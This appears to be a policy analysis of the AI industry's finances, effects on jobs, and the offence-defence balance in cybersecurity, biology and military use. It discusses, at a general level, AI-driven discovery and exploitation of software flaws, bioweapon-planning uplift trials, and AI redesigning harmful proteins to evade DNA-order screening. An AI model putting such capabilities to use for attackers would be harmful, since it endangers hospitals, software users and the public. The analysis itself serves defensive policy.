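*Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, divides the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure includes two very different businesses, so this table separates them.

| Layer | Leading companies | Profits in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia in design, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacture | Very high |
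| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with Meta building for itself | Cloud services earn well, but construction is using up the cash |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Operating losses at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Applications | No settled leaders | Uncertain |

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. It kept about 75 cents of every dollar after the direct costs of its products, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Some large customers are trying to depend on it less. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic trains its models on chips from all three companies. CNAS cites an estimate that Nvidia's competitors had about a third of the market by the end of 2025. But TSMC manufactures chips for most of these designers, so a customer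 that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on Taiwan.

Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the four companies that build the most data centres. The four invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was about $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year before.

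Whether this investment pays off depends partly on how long the chips stay useful. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. At that rate, $60 billion of servers costs $10 billion a year. If better chips make the servers obsolete in three years, they cost $20 billion a year.

Model developers are growing quickly but are not yet consistently profitable. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to rent expensive computing power at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. OpenAI is much further from profit. Its revenue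 was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and its operating loss was more than $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

Most of the expense comes from developing the next model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. It can't stop developing models to save that money because, as CNAS notes, a leading model has only a few months before a rival surpasses it and a free open model catches up. Open models already have about 30% of the market, at prices roughly 90% lower.

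CNAS finds that companies selling AI applications compete separately in each field, from law to robotics. They often buy their models from a developer that also competes with them. A popular application can still lose money. OpenAI's video app Sora was an early hit but cost more to run than it earned.

Several companies work in more than one layer. Google makes chips, runs data centres, trains models and can put them into its search engine and email. Nvidia has invested in data-centre companies and developers of models and applications, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

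### Why spending commitments discourage slowing down

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate, is due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

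Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not anyone uses its models, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If it delayed a model by six months and its competitors did not, it could lose customers while still owing much of the money.

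The contracts do not require Anthropic to use the chips for training, so it could use them to run existing models for customers, as some advocates of pacing suggest. This would work better if every company had to slow down, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. The contracts are therefore a stronger reason for Anthropic to refuse to slow down alone than to oppose a rule that slows every company. Even a shared slowdown would be risky for a company whose customers were spending more each year because the models kept improving.

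Shareholders add to the pressure. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to aim for "time-discounted revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). This measure counts a dollar earned this year as worth more than a dollar earned later, so managers who follow it will see any delay as a cost. OpenAI needs the money because its revenue has stopped growing for now. Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

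Anthropic has some protection from investor pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and a company that the founders own holds 50.1% of most other votes. Outside shareholders therefore can't use their votes to make Anthropic develop AI faster. But they can sell their shares, and Anthropic still has to pay for computing.

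### What a fall in investment would do

Telephone companies went through a similar boom in the late 1990s, when they laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic they expected to grow very quickly. American telecoms companies raised their annual investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Many investors can be ruined in this way even when they are right about a technology's importance. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that internet use kept growing and later companies used the cables.

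AI chips lose value much faster than telecoms cables, so a crash would leave less of value behind. Marciniak is reassured that profitable companies with large cash flows are doing much of the building, whereas many of the telecoms firms had borrowed heavily. This argument was good a year ago but is weaker now, because Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

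Losses could also spread because the companies finance one another. For example, Nvidia invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying Nvidia's chips. The sales are real, but Nvidia is partly funding them. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Nvidia would lose a customer and part of its investment, and data-centre owners would lose a tenant. Nvidia also has commitments to its own suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

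Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* compares the AI boom to the American housing bubble of the 2000s and opposes rescuing the companies if the boom collapses. The two are more alike in their tangled finances than in the damage a crash would likely cause. Millions of families lost their homes after 2007, while AI losses would fall first on shareholders and lenders. An AI crash could still hurt the wider economy, because many households own these shares and AI construction accounts for much of America's recent growth.

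A crash in AI investment would slow frontier AI development, but it would be a poor substitute for pacing it deliberately. Nobody could choose when the crash came, and a company short of money might cut its safety research along with everything else. A crash would probably also leave fewer developers, because OpenAI depends on investors, while Google can pay for its models from advertising.

### Software, freelance work and car making

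Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on 30 million changes that about 160,000 programmers had made on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the new Python functions that American programmers contributed. The researchers estimated that this had raised programmers' output by only 3.6%. Beginners used AI more than experienced programmers did, but only the experienced ones produced measurably more.

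The reverse happened in customer support, where AI helped beginners most. This may be because a support agent can see at once whether a suggested reply makes sense, while a new programmer may not notice that the code is wrong. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, and Amodei writes that it now produces most of the code at major AI companies. But the GitHub figures show that AI can write a large share of the code without a large gain in output.

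Freelance writers and designers can lose income when AI speeds up their work. In an experiment that Marciniak describes, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and scored 18% higher for quality. With that time saving, a freelancer who charges by the hour would earn 40% less per job and need 67% more jobs to make up for it. But Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the most exposed fields on one online marketplace had fewer jobs and lower earnings after ChatGPT and the image generators came out. A strong record of past work did not protect them. Their clients may well have gained. The study covers only one marketplace, and freelancers are much easier to replace than employees.

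In manufacturing, general-purpose robots are only beginning to work outside the laboratory. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and picking and packing is much easier than fitting a wiring harness inside a car door. A 4% failure rate would also be high for a factory. A robot that got each part right 96% of the time would complete only 44% of 20-part kits without a mistake. A manufacturer would also want to know how fast the robot works, what it costs, and how often a person has to step in.

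Factories have used simpler kinds of AI for years to predict breakdowns or spot defects. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied these uses in US census data on tens of thousands of manufacturing firms. Firms that adopted AI usually became less productive at first, and older firms had the most trouble. Early adopters eventually did better than their competitors, but this may be because the firms that survived a difficult start were better to begin with. Still, the pattern suggests that humanoid robots will take years to change a car factory after they become reliable enough to use.

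### Evidence on jobs

The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with others, such as nursing aides. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. They compared workers at the same company, so a company doing badly could not explain the result.

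Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum (2025) compared companies that adopted generative AI with similar companies that did not. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to bring generative AI into the business. From early 2023, adopters began to employ fewer junior staff than the other companies, while their senior staff kept growing in number. Adopters reduced junior employment mostly by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing staff.

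Other researchers found little or no effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the US workforce had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT appeared than in earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet. Part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish survey, which showed small time savings, to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on either.

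In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found that unemployment had not risen noticeably among workers in the occupations where people use AI most. But in the same data, people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a new job in those occupations than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant.

| Study | Who it compares | Main result | What it could get wrong |
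|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | 13% relative fall | Other causes that hit the same jobs |
| Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum | Companies that adopt AI and companies that don't | Fewer junior hires | Adopters may differ in other ways |
| Gimbel and colleagues | The whole workforce over time | Little change | Too broad to detect a small group |
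| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't | No effect on pay or hours | People whom nobody hired |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Workers in jobs with more and less actual AI use | Fewer young hires, no rise in unemployment | Small samples of young workers |

The studies contradict one another less than their headlines suggest. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce and their number fell by 13%, total employment would fall by only 0.26%, which is too small for the Yale method to detect. Unemployment figures might not show the loss either, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may work in a shop or stay at university.

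It is less clear whether AI caused the fall. Technology companies hired far too many people in 2021 and 2022, and then interest rates rose sharply. A 2022 change in US tax law also made it more expensive to employ programmers. These changes came around the time ChatGPT was released and affected some of the same occupations. Comparing workers at the same company does not rule out these other causes, because a company under pressure may well stop hiring junior programmers first. Customer service shows the same pattern, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that AI is a cause.

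AI also seems unlikely to have had a large effect on total employment by then. According to CNAS, only 18% of American businesses were using it for any business function in early 2026. Companies that adopt AI also sometimes hire more people. In research that Marciniak cites, American firms that invested more in AI before the chatbot era increased their sales and employment faster than others, though the gains went mostly to large firms. All five studies in the table predate the agents that companies began using in the second half of 2026, so they can't show how those agents are affecting jobs now.

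### Labour's share of income

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). If this continues, 2026 will be the first year with their share below half since records began in 1929.

AI could reduce the share of national income paid to workers by replacing them, but that share had been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI. Economists have blamed imports from China, weaker trade unions and the growth of very large companies. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that customers had moved to highly profitable "superstar" firms, which need few workers for each dollar they earn, while the typical company had not cut the share of its income it paid in wages.

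The AI boom can also lower employees' share of national income without replacing any workers. Nvidia's quarterly operating income rose by $41.5 billion over the past year, or $166 billion at an annual rate. In a $30 trillion economy where half of all income goes to employees, an extra $166 billion of profit would lower their share by about 0.3 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because statisticians may not count all of Nvidia's profit as American income.

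Part of the fall in the labour share may also come from how statisticians measure income. Gross income includes the money companies set aside to replace worn-out equipment, which neither workers nor owners can spend. Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so a country that buys many of them must set aside more. The labour share is therefore poor evidence that AI is taking jobs, though it shows that workers are getting a smaller part of what the economy produces.

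### When market power becomes a security problem

CNAS warns that an AI company with a monopoly would be very hard to regulate and could become "too big to fail", like the banks that governments felt obliged to rescue because so many people depended on them. A government that relied on one company's model for its hospitals, tax office and army could hardly order the company to switch it off, even if officials found a dangerous fault.

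One supplier's mistake can also disrupt many organisations at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for competition between AI developers partly to avoid a "digital monoculture". Having several developers helps less if their chips all come from Taiwan, because a blockade of the island would interrupt supplies to Nvidia, Google and Amazon together.

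Concentration has some advantages for security. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to selected defenders because few other companies had anything like it. If fifty companies had built similar models, one of them would probably have sold its model to anyone. CNAS also cites estimates that safeguards take up 5% to 16% of the computing power used to run leading models, a share that a company in a fierce price war would be tempted to cut. CNAS expects a market with a handful of developers, which would leave customers some choice and still let a government convene all the companies.

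Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and CNAS hopes that cautious business customers will reward developers for safe models. This incentive should work for faults that hurt the customer. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help somebody attack a hospital. Models that a developer uses only internally have no outside customers to complain about them.

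Electricity creates a more local kind of dependence. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Marciniak cites, and the agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030. The world can supply that much, but some places will struggle to. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. In parts of west London, where data centres had taken up much of the spare grid capacity, some housing developers were told in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

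Large clusters can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own generators at the same moment. The grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, roughly the output of a large power station, and its operators had to cut generation quickly to avoid wider failures. An attacker able to trigger such a switch could disrupt the power supply without breaking into a power station.

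### Competition, public computing, wage insurance and taxes

Competition authorities could stop a company from using its strength in one layer to control another, for example by blocking Nvidia from buying a business that its rivals depend on, or by making cloud companies let customers leave easily. This would reduce the risk of relying on one provider. But stronger competition may make developers release models sooner, and agreements to slow down together can look like illegal collusion. CNAS suggests guidance that explicitly allows companies to cooperate on safety. The authorities would have to define that cooperation narrowly to avoid the kind of cartel that Sacks warned about.

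Governments could pay for computing power. CNAS argues in NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, that the cost of computing shuts out students, small businesses and independent researchers, including those who study security. Public data centres would let outsiders test AI companies' claims, but would not end those companies' dominance at the frontier. In 2023 an American task force proposed a national research computing service that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The four largest builders of data centres together now spend that much in a little over a day. Public money would achieve more if governments concentrated on safety research and testing, which need less computing power than training a frontier model.

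Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If a programmer who earned $70,000 finds new work at $50,000, a scheme that covers half the gap would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards people for going back to work quickly. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) studied an American scheme for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the next four years. Amodei supports wage insurance, along with tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. But wage insurance does nothing for graduates who never got a first job, and the best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns this group. Tax incentives to keep existing staff could make it harder for them to get hired.

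If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments would collect less from taxes on wages just as more people needed help. Amodei suggests paying for long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising taxes on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares and other assets. The current tax system also gives employers a reason to automate. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%.

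However, higher taxes on capital may discourage investment that would have made workers more productive, and companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can relocate. A tax on AI profits would also raise little from OpenAI, which is not profitable, and for now would fall mainly on companies such as Nvidia. A tax on computing power would reach AI developers too, but a hospital running a diagnostic model would pay as much as an AI company training a new model on the same number of chips. Congress could avoid this by taxing only the computing power used for training, but it would need a reliable way to distinguish training from running a model.

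## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders both eventually gain access to each new level of AI ability. Governments would have less reason to worry about the pace of AI development if defenders gained more from each advance than attackers did. The term "offence-defence balance" refers to whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. The balance differs between software, biology and war, largely because people can repair software in days but need months to develop a vaccine and decades to develop a new submarine.

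### How long a system stays exposed

A simple way to study the balance is to ask how long a system stays open to attack after a flaw becomes public:

exposure = days to repair − days to exploit

If a hospital needs 30 days to install a repair and attackers need 3 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 27 days. AI can change how long each of these steps takes.

| Case | Days to repair | Days to exploit | Days exposed |
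|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| AI speeds up both sides | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| AI speeds up only attackers | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| AI speeds up only defenders | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Attackers find the flaw 20 days before it is public | 10 | −20 | 30 |

Attackers in this example are already fast, so more speed gains them at most three more days, while defenders can save up to 27. If AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, exposure falls by that factor.

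The formula leaves out the number of flaws and how much damage an attacker can do in a day. Cutting exposure from 27 days to 9 still leaves defenders worse off if attackers exploit more than three times as many flaws or break into more than three times as many systems a day.

It also treats repair as one step, but the company or volunteers who make the software must first write a repair, and then every user has to install it. If the makers get a good AI model first, they can finish their part before anyone else knows about the flaw. But publishing the repair shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who are slow to install it in more danger than before. In March 2017 Microsoft published a repair for a serious flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

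### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. It judged the model too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to have similar models before long.

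Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October the company merged Glasswing with another of its programmes for security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

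Language models have clearly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that on CyberGym, an academic test, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Volunteers who maintain open-source software used to complain about worthless AI-written reports, but now they receive many good ones.

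### What attackers did with the extra flaws

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year in CVE, an international register. The total for 2025 was about 48,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. About 1.4% of the 2026 flaws, or 1,363, were in VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

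If the number of flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, the number exploited doubles too. The actual increase was probably a little smaller, because the share had been higher before. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports that VulnCheck first saw evidence of attacks on 884 flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's total. The 2026 figure is equivalent to nearly 1,600 over a full year, almost 80% more than in 2025.

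Most of the increase seems to have come late in the year. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months. If the company counted the same way in November, it recorded another 868 over the next four and a half months, at more than double the earlier daily rate.

Other researchers count differently and find smaller increases. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's security research group, reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year and known exploited ones by 37%. Google recorded attacks on 141 flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), an annualized rise of about two-thirds.

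The falling share of registered flaws that attackers use does not show that attackers are struggling. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws and attacks, warns against calculating this share because more organisations are now allowed to register flaws. The register would have grown somewhat even if nobody had found anything new. The number of flaws attackers are using matters more to a hospital, and it is rising in all three counts.

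Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200, so the median fell mainly because attackers reached the remaining flaws sooner.

Organisations were taking longer to repair flaws even before the new models arrived. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median organisation took 43 days to fully repair a flaw, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws under attack, down from 38%.

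Putting these medians into the formula gives a misleading result, because they don't reflect the dangerous cases. The result is negative (43 minus 80), which suggests that the typical organisation is safe. But attackers used 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, so an organisation that takes 43 days to repair them is exposed for at least that long. Many other organisations never finish the repair.

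The US cybersecurity agency CISA responded in June by ordering federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. If attackers need one day, that leaves two days of exposure. Few hospitals or town councils could repair every flaw that quickly, so CISA asks agencies to start with those that attackers can reach from the internet, are already using, can exploit automatically, or can use to take control of a system.

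### How dangerous the AI-found flaws are

VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. The company concludes that the danger has been real but modest and that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers.

Google's figures are more worrying. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws found by AI would let an intruder run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is mostly because researchers point their AI tools at important systems. In one case, defenders' AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were within a week.

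This fits Google's broader finding that most of the growth in attacks involves flaws that already have a published fix. Google suspects that attackers use AI to study these fixes and work out which flaws they repair, although it can't see most of this directly. Attackers also look for new flaws. In May, Google stopped a planned mass attack by criminals who it believes had used AI to develop a tool for exploiting a previously unknown flaw (The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*). By November, Google was warning of a shift to attacks that AI carries out on its own, in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes its own AI defences.

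### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anyone can read and reuse Anthropic's ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. In November, it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The ledger contained 37,966 findings in total, most of which had not been reported to maintainers.

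VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a failure. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. About 1,650 findings were duplicates, which become more likely the longer a report waits.

The ledger makes the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software and so omits whatever Microsoft or Cisco fixed in their own products. It also seems to be out of date, because VulnCheck itself had traced 442 registered flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. But even if the true number of fixes were five times higher, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed.

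The delay begins with checking possible flaws. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 of them, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. It now offers a free scanner to open-source projects that sign up, which leaves more of the checking to them. Early results were poor for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

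Maintainers fix a larger share of reported bugs when someone also sends them a repair. The security firm Trail of Bits reported 2,036 possible bugs in 70 projects, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 (23%). The two programmes may have found different kinds of bugs, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that finding more flaws is no longer the most useful thing to pay for.

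AI can also repair software flaws, though less reliably than it finds them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex flaws. Both models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw but missed another. A bad repair is dangerous because people stop looking for a flaw they think is fixed. However, newer models have since replaced both, and six complex flaws are weak evidence of how well AI repairs ordinary bugs.

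Dontje argues that the surge in discovered flaws will end because AI is working through a finite stock of old code. Once developers have fixed that code and use AI to check new code before release, the number of flaws should fall. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, also expects code to become harder to attack than ever, after a risky transition. This is plausible for companies such as Microsoft and Google, but less convincing for old routers and hospital scanners whose makers no longer issue fixes, because attackers can also use AI to search that code.

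Defenders can also lose a head start early, because many people have to know about a flaw to repair it. Suppose researchers privately report a critical flaw in software that runs most websites. If one of the people preparing the repair leaks the flaw, attackers can start working on an attack before the repair is ready. A large news site could shut down for a day and then install the repair, but a small business that updates its website twice a year might stay exposed for months.

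### How much AI helps with biological weapons

In biology, AI has helped people much more with questions and plans than with laboratory work. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested virologists on practical problems in their own specialities. The virologists averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models answered security-related biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet.

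In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Experts gave the plans an average score of 63% when participants had used Claude Opus 4 and 25% when they had used only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training obtain such a weapon, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

Laboratory results are much weaker. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with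 a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect from those models but not a moderate one, and current models are much better.

Even with good advice, a novice is limited by the physical work, which takes materials, equipment and practice, and some skills are hard to learn from text. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed. Automated laboratories that accept orders online could make this work less of an obstacle, unless their operators check customers and orders as DNA suppliers are supposed to.

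AI may be more dangerous in the hands of experts than in the hands of novices. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. AI can also help experts do new things. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used it to design about 300 complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked. Skilled staff still had to build and test the designs. These viruses can't infect people and might help treat infections that resist antibiotics.

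### Why defence is slower in biology

IFP suggests that some fields, such as engineered viruses, may be "offense-dominant", meaning that defenders cannot develop or deploy a defence in time to meet a new AI capability. In the case of Covid-19, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their vaccine two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine 342 days after the genome was published. Almost all of that time went on trials and preparing to manufacture the vaccine, so a model that designed it in a minute would have saved less than 1% of the time.

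Several governments and vaccine makers now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a great achievement, but Covid-19's official death toll had passed 150,000 by the hundredth day after its genome was published. Once a vaccine is ready, people still have to be vaccinated one by one, and some will refuse.

Defences that work against many diseases are more promising because governments can prepare them in advance. They include good masks, cleaner indoor air, waste water monitoring and screening of DNA orders. Early access to AI can help with screening. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. They told the suppliers privately and helped them improve the software before publishing in *Science* in 2025. The improved software caught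 about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This was much like fixing a software flaw before announcing it, but it guards only the ordering of DNA, and only from suppliers that screen.

### What armed forces use frontier models for

Most military use of frontier models is for office work and analysis. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to about three million staff for tasks such as research and drafting documents.

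Some uses are much closer to combat. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again during strikes on Iran. The public doesn't know how much difference Claude made.

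Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed American security officials and experts for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. Interviewees often said that the deciding factor was whether armed forces could adopt the technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared AI to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. The interviewees also feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and make wars politically easier to start.

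The paper gives an example of how AI could upset deterrence. The US Navy's Columbia-class submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find and destroy them. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of ordinary progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had gone on its first patrol. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but the example shows how poorly procurement that takes decades suits a technology that changes every few months. In the exposure formula, the time to repair would be the time it takes to design and build a new fleet.

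### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human in control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and in late February Hegseth gave it a deadline to do so. He threatened either to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to force it to cooperate under a law meant for emergencies. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as essential.

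When the deadline passed on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Hours later, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but the text relied heavily on existing law. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

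Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation that the department had made under another law.

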